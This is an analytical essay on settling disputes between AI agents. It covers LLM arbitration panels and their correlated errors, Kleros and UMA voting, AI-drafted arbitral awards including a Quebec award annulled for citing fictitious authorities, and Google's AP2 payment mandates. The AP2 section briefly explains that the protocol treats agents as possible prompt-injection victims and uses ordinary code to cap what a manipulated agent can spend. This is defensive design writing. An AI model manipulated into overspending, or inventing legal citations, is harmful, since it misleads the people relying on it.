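If Ruth files nothing within 72 hours of delivery, the escrow pays Omar. Stone expects this default to settle most deals. Sellers need a rule like this, or a buyer could delay payment forever by not answering. But the rule treats a buyer who never looked at the work the same as one who was happy with it. Ruth could lose her right to complain during a four-day holiday. If her agents bought hundreds of things a month, a low rate of disputes might mean only that she had stopped checking.

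One of Stone's safeguards against harassment would make this worse. It limits each principal's filings to 0.5% of their transactions over 30 days. Taken literally, this limit would prevent a business with fewer than 200 transactions in that period from filing any complaint.

Ruth could appoint a delegate to file for her. Stone's examples are an outside lawyer and a company's compliance team, but the draft does not require the delegate to be a person. If Ruth could appoint another AI system, that system could turn her agent's flags into binding complaints without her seeing them. The rule that only principals can file would then no longer ensure that a human had decided to file each complaint.

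SwarmSync chooses who is on the list of arbitrators. The random draw prevents Ruth and Omar from picking a friendly panel, but it cannot correct a list that favors sellers or relies on one AI model. Stone acknowledges that a single operator could dominate the list and proposes to decentralize it in a later version.

The people on the list may also not be involved in an $800 dispute. A buyer can mark a requirement in the order as "human review required", but this label sends the dispute to arbitration, and an AI panel handles deals of that size. Stone describes these panels as a model plus a "curated checker" and does not say whether the checker is human. An appeal goes to five other arbitrators, who also don't have to be human, and their ruling is final.

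The draft contradicts itself about what happens if the panel misses its four-hour deadline. Under its table of rules, the $800 goes back to Ruth. The text below the table recommends keeping the money in escrow and appointing another panel, and allows an automatic refund only if the parties agreed to one in advance. Stone's April 2026 version of *ADRP* required a refund in both places, so the September revision probably changed the text but not the table.

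The new text is better, because an automatic refund gives a dishonest buyer a reason to overload the arbitrators. But until Stone corrects the table, two programs that follow the draft could send the same $800 to different places.

### Why five judges may be little better than one

The case for a panel is that its members can outvote a mistaken colleague. Suppose five judges are each wrong 10% of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority is wrong when three, four or five of them are wrong, and the chance of this is

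10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086.

The 10 is the number of ways to choose which three judges are wrong, and the 5 is the number of ways to choose which four are wrong. The panel errs in about 0.9% of cases, compared with 10% for a single judge.

Requiring four votes makes wrongful overrides even rarer but valid complaints harder to win. With the same judges, Ruth would lose about 8% of the time when her complaint was valid.

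All of this assumes that the judges err independently. Suppose instead that half of each judge's errors come from something that misleads all five, such as a page missing from the evidence. All five are then wrong together in 5% of cases. In the other 95%, each errs independently about 5.3% of the time, which keeps each judge's overall error rate at 10%. The panel is now wrong in about 5.1% of cases, six times as often as before, and adding more judges could not bring this below 5%.

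Statisticians measure such overlap as a correlation, which is 0 if two judges' errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. It is about 0.47 in this example, and real language models have shown higher correlations.

### Three models and 1,189 questions

Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, had three language models settle 1,189 questions from Kalshi, a prediction market where people bet on events, such as whether a bill will become law. Someone has to rule on what happened before the winners can collect. Kota compared the models' answers with Kalshi's own rulings.

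The models were DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3-70B and one from OpenAI, which the paper calls GPT-5 Nano in the text and GPT-4o in the tables. Each had to answer yes or no and state its confidence, and all three read the same web sources. Individually, they were right 81% to 82% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time:

0.82³ + 3 × 0.82² × 0.18 ≈ 0.91.

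The actual figure was 82.93%, half a percentage point better than the best single model. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time.

Some of this overlap came from the shared sources. All three models wrongly answered no when asked whether the actor Glen Powell would host *Saturday Night Live*, and none of the ten sources mentioned him. Separate searches might have helped there, but arbitrators under ADRP would also read a common file of evidence.

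The models could also all misread good evidence in the same way. They had figures suggesting that a budget bill would cut more than $800 billion from Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes, but all three answered no because no source confirmed that the bill had become law. Stone recommends drawing arbitrators from different model providers and checking whether pairs of them rule too much alike. Both precautions are sensible, but Kota's models came from three different companies and still made the same mistake.

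Kota also let the models read one another's reasoning and reconsider, and accuracy fell to 76.11%. He blames persuasive but wrong arguments, yet the models changed only 88 of 3,567 answers, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better. Accuracy fell by about seven percentage points, far more than a net loss of two correct answers can explain, so most of the drop must have arisen before the debate, perhaps because Kota used different instructions in the debate version. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that debate does harm, and it gives no reason to expect debate to help.

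The most useful result concerns which cases to leave to people. Kota sorted the questions by whether the models agreed and whether their average confidence was above or below the median of 0.91:

| Models' answers | Questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous, high confidence | 563 | 97.87% |
| Unanimous, lower confidence | 415 | 75.42% |
| Split, two against one | 211 | 57.82% |

If the AI panel settled only the questions on which its models agreed unanimously and with high confidence, it would decide 47.4% of the total, make 12 errors, and leave 626 to people. Agreement alone would be a much weaker test, because the models were unanimously wrong on another 102 questions.

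ADRP has no comparable rule. It sends a $1,200 dispute to people even if every model would agree on the answer, and leaves an $800 dispute to an AI panel even if its models disagree and have low confidence. A value threshold limits the cost of each error but doesn't identify the cases where an error is likely.

Kota's 97.87% may not carry over to disputes between agents, because he found the dividing line and measured its accuracy on the same questions. Most of those were also ordinary questions that a news report could settle, whereas people who pay a fee to file a dispute usually have a point of real disagreement. Even among ordinary questions, accuracy varied widely by subject, from 92.9% on sports to 58.0% on companies. Newer models should make fewer mistakes, but voting will do little to improve a panel's accuracy if its models still make the same mistakes as each other.

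### Kleros pays jurors to agree

Kleros and UMA already settle disputes by having human strangers vote, which makes them a useful comparison for AI panels. Kleros has operated since 2018 and reports more than a thousand cases and more than 760 active jurors. *Towards a Privacy-Preserving Dispute Resolution Protocol on Ethereum* (2023) reported more than 1,500 disputes on Kleros, compared with fewer than 50 on Aragon Court, a similar service.

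The Kleros white paper describes a hypothetical juror, a software developer in Nairobi who looks for cases about websites on his bus ride to work. Would-be jurors deposit Kleros's digital token, PNK, and a larger deposit gives them a better chance of selection. Jurors who vote with the majority earn a fee and a share of the deposits that the minority loses.

Jurors therefore profit from predicting how the others will vote. Kleros relies on the truth being the answer that everyone expects everyone else to choose, which game theorists call a Schelling point. It cannot directly check whether jurors have read the evidence, but argues that careless ones will end up in the minority and lose money.

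That is plausible for clear cases, but *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (2020) noted that nobody had measured Kleros's error rate. The incentive could also bring back shared errors, because a juror paid to match the others has a good reason to ask the popular chatbot they are likely to ask.

Kleros' *Integrations FAQ* gives the cost of a case as the number of jurors times the fee for each, plus a charge for using the blockchain. Kleros recommends lower fees for moderating online content than for checking software for bugs. *Accord* (2026), which proposes a rival system, explains that each appeal doubles the number of jurors and adds one. At $20 per juror, three jurors would cost $60, the seven on a first appeal $140, and the 15 on a second $300. A dispute over an $800 translation that went through two appeals would therefore cost $500 in juror fees.

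The larger panels do protect against someone who buys influence. If one person held a quarter of all the deposited tokens and everyone else voted honestly, that person would hold a majority on a three-seat panel about 16% of the time, on a seven-seat panel 7% of the time, and on a 15-seat panel less than 2% of the time.

### UMA lets anyone object

UMA settles questions for Polymarket, another prediction market. Someone proposes an answer and puts up a bond, a sum they lose if the answer is wrong. The answer stands if nobody disputes it during a challenge period, which currently lasts from two hours to two days, according to UMA.

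UMA also treats silence as acceptance, but that silence is better evidence than Ruth's. Anyone can dispute a proposal on UMA, and a successful challenger earns part of the proposer's bond, so strangers have a reason to look for mistakes. Under ADRP, only the parties and their delegates can object.

UMA reports that 99.8% of requests are settled without a dispute. The undisputed share is a little lower on Polymarket. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) counts 1,604 disputes among 159,447 proposals up to November 2025, so 1.0% were disputed. In current versions of Polymarket's software, a first dispute usually restarts the process, and a second sends the question to UMA's voters.

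Voters deposit UMA's own token, vote in secret over 24 hours, and reveal their votes over the next 24. An answer wins if it has the support of 65% of all deposited tokens. Anyone who voted for another answer, or did not vote, loses some tokens to the majority. Nechepurenko found that the median time from a second dispute to a settlement was between 2.8 and 3.7 days, depending on the version of the software, compared with the four hours ADRP promises for an AI ruling.

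Many of these disputes are simple. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Oracle Is Not Enough* that 53.93% of the 3,323 UMA votes they examined ended in a ruling of "too early", meaning someone had proposed an answer before the market's rules allowed one. A program that checks dates could presumably prevent many such disputes without a panel.

The number of disputes could still overwhelm human voters. If 1% of deals between agents led to a dispute, a million deals would produce 10,000 disputes, three times the number of votes that Liu and colleagues examined. Even if Kota's rule worked as well on disputes as it did on ordinary questions, it would leave about 5,300 of them to people and settle about 100 wrongly.

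### When the voters get it wrong

In March 2025, a Polymarket market with about $7 million in trades let people bet on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. Ukraine had not agreed, but UMA's vote settled the market as yes. *Accord* attributes the result to one actor with about 25% of the voting power.

A quarter of the votes is far less than the 65% needed to win. But voters in the minority lose tokens, so some may follow a large holder even when they think that holder is wrong. *SoK* (2025), a survey of such markets, describes this fear and reports that the five largest wallets controlled 45.6% of UMA's votes. The 13 largest together controlled more than 65%, enough to decide any question.

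Nobody can appeal to a higher authority, because UMA treats the vote's result as the correct answer. Liu and colleagues propose letting anyone who posts a bond send a ruling to a trusted reviewer. The reviewer could take the deposits of voters who supported a false answer. They also propose paying voters according to how much work a question takes. In their simulation, 99% of the disputes that the system accepted needed no more than about $120 in rewards, under their middle estimate of voters' costs.

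Their proof that cheating would be unprofitable assumes that every question has a correct answer, but some of the most expensive disputes do not clearly have one. Traders bet more than $200 million on whether Ukraine's president Volodymyr Zelenskyy would wear a suit before July 2025. He wore a dark jacket, shirt and trousers to a NATO summit, and UMA's voters ruled that this was not a suit. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) reported a similar argument over whether an interim agreement met the market's requirement of a "permanent" peace. In July 2026, *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reported on a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's process for deciding outcomes is open to manipulation.

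AI models often reach the same rulings as UMA's voters. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) tested five models on 259 disputed Polymarket markets. DeepSeek V3.1 matched UMA's final answer in 89.58% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 88.03%, and the weakest model in 71.43%. The models could search the web but were told to use only information from before the vote.

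These figures measure agreement with UMA, so a model would get credit for endorsing a manipulated vote. They are some evidence that a good model could replace the voters in most cases and decide far faster, but not that it would avoid the voters' mistakes.

Wen and colleagues also asked four models to predict from a market's rules whether it would end in a dispute. The best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They conclude that disputes arise mainly from later events and conflicting reports. That is discouraging for ADRP, which depends on buyers anticipating what could go wrong and writing a test for it.

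### Beyond the money in escrow

Kleros acknowledges that international agreements do not recognise its rulings as arbitration. It can still enforce them when a program holds the disputed money and pays the winner. Stone has also become more cautious about legal enforceability. The April version described ADRP's signed terms as compliant with the Federal Arbitration Act, the main US law on arbitration, but the September version advises companies not to promise that a court will enforce those terms.

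Escrow may be enough for a refund of $800. But if a mechanic follows the bad translation and ruins a customer's $3,000 bicycle, an ADRP panel can still only divide the money that Ruth paid for the manual. To recover the $3,000 from Omar, she would need a decision that a court would enforce.

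## When an AI drafts the award and a human signs it

A court that enforces an arbitration award generally doesn't check whether the arbitrator was right, because both sides agreed to let that person decide. This justification is weaker if an AI system decided the case and the arbitrator only signed. The American Arbitration Association now offers awards that an AI system drafts and a human arbitrator reviews, revises and signs. A Quebec court has annulled a signed award because it concluded that the arbitrator had handed part of his job to AI.

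### From submissions to signature

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) opened its AI Arbitrator on 3 November 2025. The service takes construction disputes between two parties who rely on documents alone, without witnesses, according to the AAA's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). Both parties must opt in, or the case follows the AAA's ordinary process. The AAA built the system with QuantumBlack, McKinsey's AI division, and trained it on more than 1,500 past construction awards, according to *International Arbitration* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Akin Gump.

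Suppose a builder refits Ruth's bicycle shop and claims $20,000 for extra work that she says she never approved. Both sides submit their arguments, evidence and legal authorities. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* describes what happens next. The AI system summarises the submissions, and each side can correct the summaries. If the system writes that Ruth approved the extra work when she had only asked for a price, she can correct it. The system then writes an overview of the case, with a timeline and the key issues, which the parties can also comment on.

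After that, only the human arbitrator sees the system's work. The arbitrator edits the system's summary of the key issues and comments on its analysis of them. The system then drafts an award for the arbitrator to revise and issue. If the analysis treats Ruth's request for a price as approval, the arbitrator has to catch the mistake, because Ruth cannot see the analysis and object before the award binds her.

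Andrew Barton, who oversees the service, told Akin Gump that a human arbitrator "remains responsible for the decision and the signed award." But the firm notes that the AAA's rules exempt arbitrators from liability. If the arbitrator signed a bad draft, Ruth would probably have to ask a court to annul the award, and could not expect the arbitrator to compensate her.

### Savings claimed before the first award

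The AAA claims that the service cuts costs by 35% to 45% and time by 20% to 25%, but these figures are not based on finished cases. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) reported similar numbers in December 2025 as savings the AAA expected. According to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), the system had not produced its first award as of March 2026.

The AAA has also projected that a typical case will take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, a reduction of 40% to 50%. That is about twice the other figure of 20% to 25%, though the two are compatible if the lower one is a minimum, as Quinn Emanuel describes it. The AAA has not published the data behind either claim.

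Quinn Emanuel attributes the lack of awards partly to the need for both parties' consent. Once a dispute has begun, a party that benefits from delay has little reason to choose a faster process. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574 (Umberg)* (2026) quotes an article reporting that Bridget McCormack, then the AAA's chief executive, had told the *Wall Street Journal* in January that the AAA was receiving a flood of requests to use the tool. However, one party's request cannot start a case unless the other party agrees.

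The AAA appears not to have published a case count since then, or any figures on how often arbitrators change the draft. It had promised to add other industries, dispute types and higher-value claims in 2026. So far the main addition seems to be the Resolution Simulator, announced in March (American Arbitration Association, 2026). A single party to a construction dispute can use it to get a non-binding prediction of how an arbitrator might decide.

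The service would need many more human arbitrators to handle disputes among large populations of agents. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) names nine arbitrators on its page. With 10,000 disputes, each would review about 1,100 cases. The AAA could recruit more, but the number of human reviews would still grow in proportion to the number of disputes. Even with a 45% saving, the parties could resolve only about 1.8 times as many cases for the same money.

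### An award that cited five false authorities

The Quebec case involved no AI agents. A care provider and its trade association faced a public health authority before one human arbitrator. The Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026) sets out the facts.

Osman, a company that houses and cares for adults, signed two agreements with the health authority in August 2019. It later claimed about C$1,225,000 for a period when it had places available but received no payment. The authority gave its final refusal on 3 November 2021. The contract then allowed 90 days to send a written notice of disagreement, so the authority put the deadline at 1 February 2022. Osman's trade association, ARIHQ, sent the notice on 1 August 2024, two and a half years after that deadline.

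The contract required the parties to pick an arbitrator from a list of ten, and they appointed Michel Jeanniot. He heard them for half a day in July 2025. A month later, he ruled that the deadline was valid and dismissed the claim without deciding whether Osman deserved the money.

In his own analysis, Jeanniot relied on five authorities: a legal article, three court decisions and an earlier arbitration award. The Quebec Superior Court found that none of them existed. The reference numbers of the three court decisions belonged to unrelated cases. Jeanniot cited the arbitration award to show that a tribunal had accepted a 30-day time limit in a contract. The nearest real decision was about a 30-day limit in Quebec's Labour Code, so it did not support his point.

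### Why one argument failed and the other succeeded

Osman and ARIHQ first argued that the award was contrary to public policy, because Quebec law gives people three years to sue over a broken contract and forbids them to agree on a different limitation period. The Quebec Superior Court rejected this argument. A court cannot annul an award because the arbitrator misread the law, even a law of public policy, unless the result itself conflicts with fundamental principles. The 90-day rule also set a condition that Osman had to meet before it had a right to sue, so it was not a limitation period. Quebec's Court of Appeal had already upheld a similar rule that gave a contractor 120 days to give notice of a claim.

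Jeanniot could therefore have cited a real case for much the same conclusion. His award might well have survived if he had.

The successful argument was that he had not followed the agreed arbitration procedure. The Quebec Superior Court reasoned that parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to expect that person to make the decision. It noted that judges often discover their first impression was wrong only when they try to write reasons for it. Arbitrators must also keep their deliberations confidential so that the award reflects only their own opinion. The court concluded that an arbitrator may use clerks, research assistants and translators, but may not delegate the decision or let someone else take over writing the reasons.

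The evidence of delegation was indirect. The health authority objected that no expert had testified that Jeanniot used AI, and the judgment records no admission from him. Because every legal authority he relied on was fictitious, the court inferred, on the balance of probabilities, that he had delegated his authority and failed to review the result.

The false citations are much stronger evidence that Jeanniot did not check the text than that AI made his decision. He could have made up his mind after the hearing and used a chatbot only to find supporting cases. The court did not discuss that possibility. It found the breach serious because the missing cases were central to his reasoning, and a party could reasonably believe that he would have reconsidered if he had looked for them.

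Some of the court's broader warnings about AI are less convincing. For example, it said that whatever a user gives an AI tool enters the tool's database and may later reach other users. Some public services carry that risk, but a private system can be set up to prevent it.

On 22 April 2026, the court annulled the award and ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days. It did not order the health authority to pay Osman's claim, and the new arbitrator could also find that the notice came too late. More than four and a half years after first asking for the money, Osman still had no ruling on whether it was owed any. *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (Mayer Brown, 2026) calls this the first publicly reported annulment over AI-generated reasoning.

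### What a signatory has to do

After this ruling, an arbitrator in Quebec who signs an award must also reach the decision personally, remain in control of the reasons, and check that the cited authorities exist and support those reasons. The Quebec Superior Court added that false references or AI drafting will not always invalidate an award. A court must weigh how serious the breach was, whether it damaged the integrity of the process, and how far it affected the result, so an invented citation on a minor point might not invalidate the award.

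The health authority had pointed to two earlier cases in which Canada's Federal Court upheld immigration decisions made using software called Chinook. Those cases did not help its argument, because an officer had made each decision and Chinook is an Excel-based tool that displays applicants' information more conveniently. The AAA's system does far more, since it analyses the dispute and proposes an outcome.

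But the AAA, unlike Jeanniot, has the parties' consent to use AI. The Quebec award failed because Jeanniot departed from the procedure the parties had agreed to. Parties who opt in to the AAA's service agree to an AI analysis and an AI draft, so an arbitrator who uses them is following the procedure. The parties also agree to human review, so an arbitrator who signed the draft without reading it would break the agreement, as Jeanniot did.

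Lawyers who have examined the question mostly expect courts to uphold AI-drafted awards that a human has reviewed. Troutman Pepper Locke argues that courts will probably accept them because a human reviews, edits and issues each award. The firm expects losing parties to challenge disclosure, the fairness of the proceedings, and whether the human exercised independent judgment. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* similarly argues that AI drafting would not have been enough to annul the award in the Quebec case if Jeanniot had verified the authorities he cited.

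The same commentary notes that Quebec's rule closely matches one in the New York Convention, the treaty under which countries enforce each other's arbitration awards. Courts elsewhere may therefore find the ruling useful. Akin Gump is more cautious about enforcement abroad, because a losing party could argue that an AI-drafted award was not "made by arbitrators", as the treaty requires, or that it violates public policy in the country where the winner wants to collect. The firm thinks having a human make the final decision reduces the first risk but may not eliminate it.

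The case for allowing reviewed drafts is strong, particularly since the Quebec court accepts help from human clerks. The court's point about writing is harder to answer. The AAA's arbitrator reads a finished analysis before writing a decision, and so may never try to justify a conclusion and find that they can't. An arbitrator can still test the draft by looking for the best argument against it, but a signature doesn't show whether they did.

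### Detecting an award that nobody examined

Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could detect excessive reliance on AI when an award has no obvious errors such as invented cases. The false citations were essentially all the evidence against Jeanniot. A program can quickly check whether a cited decision exists, so an arbitrator who signs unread drafts could easily avoid leaving such evidence. If Jeanniot had used such a program and replaced the false cases with real ones, the court would have had a legally defensible award and no reason to suspect him.

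A record of edits would help, but it wouldn't reliably show how carefully the arbitrator reviewed the draft, because a careful reader may find nothing to change and even fifty edits may only correct punctuation. Even an arbitrator who reads every word may accept a bad argument, because people who review a machine's suggestions often defer to them. Since arbitrators must keep their deliberations secret, a losing party may not be able to obtain the record.

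Large numbers make one kind of check easier. Suppose the AAA's arbitrators reject the proposed outcome in 10% of cases on average. An arbitrator who is just as careful as the others, and gets similar cases, would approve 20 drafts in a row with a probability of

0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%.

That would not be suspicious. But the probability of approving 100 in a row is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%, which would justify a closer look. The AAA holds the drafts and the final awards, so it could make this comparison without revealing anyone's deliberations. The comparison would identify an arbitrator who may not be reading the drafts, but Ruth still would not know whether he had read the one in her case.

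As a more direct safeguard, the arbitrator could write a provisional decision, with brief reasons, before seeing the AI's analysis. This would restore some of the benefit of writing the award oneself and create evidence that a court could examine if the law allowed it. It would also take up some of the time the AI is supposed to save.

### LaPaglia v. Valve

An American court had an earlier chance to decide when an arbitrator's use of AI invalidates an award, but it dismissed the case without deciding this. In April 2025, John LaPaglia, who had lost an arbitration against the video game company Valve, asked a federal court in California to annul the award, arguing that the arbitrator had "outsourced his adjudicative role" to AI. The arbitrator issued the 29-page award 15 days after the final written arguments, over the winter holidays, according to the Silicon Valley Arbitration and Mediation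 Center's *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*.

LaPaglia's evidence was weaker than Osman's. The award contained claims about the gaming industry that he said neither side had presented, including one about horror elements on the children's platform Roblox. He also alleged that the arbitrator had mentioned using ChatGPT for writing in the past and wanting to finish before a trip. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourced His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025) recounts that a law clerk for LaPaglia's lawyer then asked ChatGPT who had written the Roblox paragraph, and it answered that the awkward phrasing and repetition suggested AI.

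A chatbot's opinion about style is poor evidence, since people also write awkward and repetitive paragraphs. The unsupported facts are more troubling, but a human arbitrator could have misremembered them or found them online. Valve replied that an arbitrator had recently sanctioned LaPaglia's lawyer for submitting AI-fabricated citations, and that LaPaglia's petition attributed a quotation to an 1853 case that did not contain it.

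In December 2025, Judge Ruth Bermudez Montenegro dismissed the petition for lack of jurisdiction. The dispute raised no question of federal law and did not involve enough money to be brought to federal court on other grounds, which requires more than $75,000. She did not rule on whether the arbitrator had used AI or whether that would have been wrong.

A better-supported challenge might also fail in the United States. In Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), the law professor David Horton explains that the Federal Arbitration Act allows courts to overturn an award only if the arbitrator exceeded their powers, committed misconduct or showed bias. Courts generally cannot examine the reasoning, and Horton doubts that an invented citation would be enough on its own to overturn an award. He was speaking before the Quebec ruling, which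 involved a more serious problem than a single invented citation.

### Awards with no human arbitrator

If an arbitrator's review is hard to verify, the parties might prefer to skip it. A professional arbitrator's fee could consume much of the $800 at stake in Ruth's dispute over a translated manual. Two businesses might reasonably prefer a cheap, fast AI ruling that is occasionally wrong to a human decision neither can afford.

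The legal argument for enforcing such a ruling is that the parties agreed to accept it. Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, told Bloomberg Government that the Federal Arbitration Act tells courts to enforce arbitration agreements according to their terms. Congress did not have AI arbitrators in mind when it passed the act in 1925, but it also did not clearly define arbitration. Schmitz raises the possibility that courts should also enforce an agreement to accept a machine's decision, though she considers enforcement questionable if no human signs off on the award.

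Both sides of this argument can cite the Quebec ruling. The court annulled Jeanniot's award largely out of respect for the parties' choice of decision-maker, and if they had chosen an AI, the same respect would favor enforcing its decision. But the court also relied on public confidence in arbitration, which two parties cannot waive on behalf of everyone else. The underlying disagreement is whether human judgment is essential to arbitration or just something parties have usually wanted.

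Consent is also more convincing from some parties than from others. Two construction companies can compare the AAA's service with ordinary arbitration and pick one. An employee or a customer usually has to accept the terms offered. The AAA expects its tool to expand eventually into employment and consumer disputes. If an AI agent accepts the contract, its principal may not know that the contract provides for AI arbitration.

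### Laws that require a human to decide

California now limits what parties and arbitrators can choose. Its governor signed SB 574 on 30 September 2026, and most California laws take effect the following January. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), bars arbitrators from delegating "any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI. They also may not rely on AI-generated information from outside the case record unless they tell the parties beforehand and, where practical, let them comment.

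An earlier version went further and would have prohibited arbitrators from delegating to AI any task that could influence a decision, or using AI to replace their own analysis of the facts and the law. The law firm Reed Smith (2026) concluded that parties to California-based arbitrations could not have used the AAA's AI Arbitrator under an early version of the bill. The AAA opposed the bill unless it was amended, warning that its safeguards could impede responsible innovation.

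The legislature dropped those two prohibitions but kept the ban on delegating any part of the process, without defining delegation. The AAA can argue that its arbitrators delegate nothing because they review every step and make the final decision. It can also point out that legislators removed the broader ban on influential tasks. But the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had described the bill's prohibitions as mostly different ways of expressing the same principle. If that is right, removing some of them changed little, and an AI analysis of the key issues might still count as part of the decision.

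Federal law could also override the ban. Supreme Court precedent prevents states from interfering with fundamental attributes of arbitration, and Horton told Bloomberg Government that a categorical state ban on AI would risk conflicting with this rule. A California arbitrator who relies too heavily on AI may therefore defend the award by challenging the ban.

SB 574 also leaves a gap, because it regulates what an arbitrator delegates but doesn't explicitly require the arbitrator to be human. If a contract appoints only an AI system, no human arbitrator has delegated anything. Some European laws are clearer. Article 1450 of France's Code of Civil Procedure, which covers domestic arbitration, and Article 13 of Spain's Arbitration Act allow only natural persons to serve as arbitrators, which excludes both companies and programs.

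The European Union's AI Act instead regulates the tools. According to Akin Gump, it classifies AI that helps judges interpret facts and apply the law as high-risk, and includes similar uses in arbitration. Users of such a system must carry out the human oversight measures its provider specifies, keep logs and report serious incidents. The logs could give a court better evidence than the Quebec judge had. However, these duties will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

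## Permission signed in advance: payment mandates and the Legal Context Protocol

An arbitrator signs an AI-drafted award after the system has finished, but a shopper can sign before an AI agent acts, setting limits on what it may buy that ordinary programs then enforce. Google designed its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) for this purpose and announced it in September 2025. In April 2026, Google released version 0.2 and donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards. A FIDO working group will review and develop it further, according to PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance*.

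AP2 relies on digital signatures, which are strings of characters that software computes from a document and a secret key that only the signer should hold. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that the signature came from this document and that secret key. The check fails if even one character of the document has changed.

### What the user signs

In the first version of AP2, the user signed an intent mandate to describe what the agent could buy in their absence, or a cart mandate to approve an exact order. A payment mandate showed the card network and the bank that an AI agent was involved and whether the user was present.

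The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, replaces these with checkout mandates, which cover the order, and payment mandates, which cover the money. An open mandate sets limits for a purchase the agent hasn't found yet, and a closed mandate authorises one exact purchase.

| Current mandate | What it authorises | Who signs it | Closest earlier mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open checkout | Orders within limits on sellers and items | User | Intent |
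| Closed checkout | One exact order | User if present, otherwise the agent | Cart |
| Open payment | Payments within limits on amount, date and payee | User | Intent |
| Closed payment | One exact payment | User if present, otherwise the agent | Payment |

AP2 also lets the company that provides the agent sign for the user, once the user has consented. The signature then proves only that the company vouches for the user's consent.

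### Buying with and without the user

Suppose Lena wants to book a flight and has her phone with her. AP2's *Flow Examples* sets out the steps. Her agent chooses a flight, and the airline signs an order with the price. A screen run by ordinary code, not a language model, shows Lena the purchase. She approves it, perhaps with her fingerprint, and the software behind the screen signs the two closed mandates. The company that holds her card details checks the payment mandate and releases a payment token. The airline checks that Lena approved the order it offered, then takes the payment.

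If Lena will be away, she signs two open mandates instead. They contain her limits and her agent's public key, so no other agent can use them. When the agent finds a suitable flight, it signs the closed mandates with its own key and presents them together with the open ones. The airline checks the order against Lena's limits, and the payment companies check the payment. A sample in the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* allows an agent to spend up to $200 on one pair of sneakers from one shop and expires after an hour.

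AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so they treat every agent as a possible attacker and require ordinary code to do all the checking. A manipulated agent might still choose a bad flight, but it could not get a $4,000 payment past a $3,000 limit. Protection against using one mandate for several orders is weaker, because it relies mainly on the agent's own software refusing to sign a second order. AP2 allows payment companies to reject duplicates but does not require them to.

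The new mandates also help an agent bargain. Under the first version, the seller received the intent mandate, which in one of AP2's examples revealed the buyer's reservation price, a $1,000 budget for concert tickets. Version 0.2 puts the spending limit in the payment mandate, which goes to the payment companies. But a seller may also act as its own payment processor, and would then see the limit. The seller would already have signed a price by then, but it could refuse the payment and quote a higher price, or charge more next time.

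### A $3,000 holiday and a non-refundable fare

Someone who tells an agent to book a holiday for under $3,000 has approved a budget but not every choice the agent makes within it, as PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) points out.

Suppose Lena allows her agent to spend up to $3,000 by Friday with one airline and one hotel. The hotel costs $1,800. The airline offers the same flight for $1,200 with a full refund if she cancels, or for $900 with no refund. The agent books the hotel and the cheaper fare for a total of $2,700. On Saturday Lena's child falls ill, and she cancels the trip. The hotel refunds her, but the airline does not.

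The signed mandates and receipts prove that Lena approved a $3,000 budget and a Friday deadline, that her agent signed this order, and that the airline offered and accepted it at $900. A sample order in AP2's documentation includes the words "30-day returns", so an airline could write "no refunds" into the order it signs. The records would then prove that the agent accepted an order containing that term, but would not show whether Lena accepted the term.

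Her budget cannot settle the question, because the refundable fare would also have fitted it (1,200 + 1,800 = 3,000). Which fare is better depends on the chance q that she cancels. The refundable fare costs her 1,200 × (1 − q) on average, so it is cheaper when

1,200 × (1 − q) < 900, which means q > 1/4.

Somebody who rarely cancels would be glad to save $300. Lena might have preferred to pay more, because her child's asthma often disrupts their plans. Neither the agent nor anyone who later reviews the purchase can tell from the mandate how likely she is to cancel.

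### Could Lena have signed something better?

Under the first version of AP2, Lena's intent mandate could have made refundability a condition and recorded, in ordinary language, how the agent understood her request. Version 0.2 still requires the agent to repeat the task back to her, but the mandate has no defined field for that restatement. The limits AP2 now defines cover sellers, items, amounts, dates, payment methods and repeat purchases, but not refunds.

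Even "a holiday" is hard to express in a payment mandate. The limit on items is a list of product codes, so Lena would have to choose acceptable flights before her agent had searched for them. If refundable fares had their own codes, she could list only those. If she left out the list, her agent could buy anything the airline and hotel sell. She would therefore sign something much narrower or broader than what she asked for.

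She also has to choose the right spending limit. The airline and the hotel take separate payments, so a $3,000 limit on each payment could let the agent spend $6,000. AP2 has a separate limit for the total.

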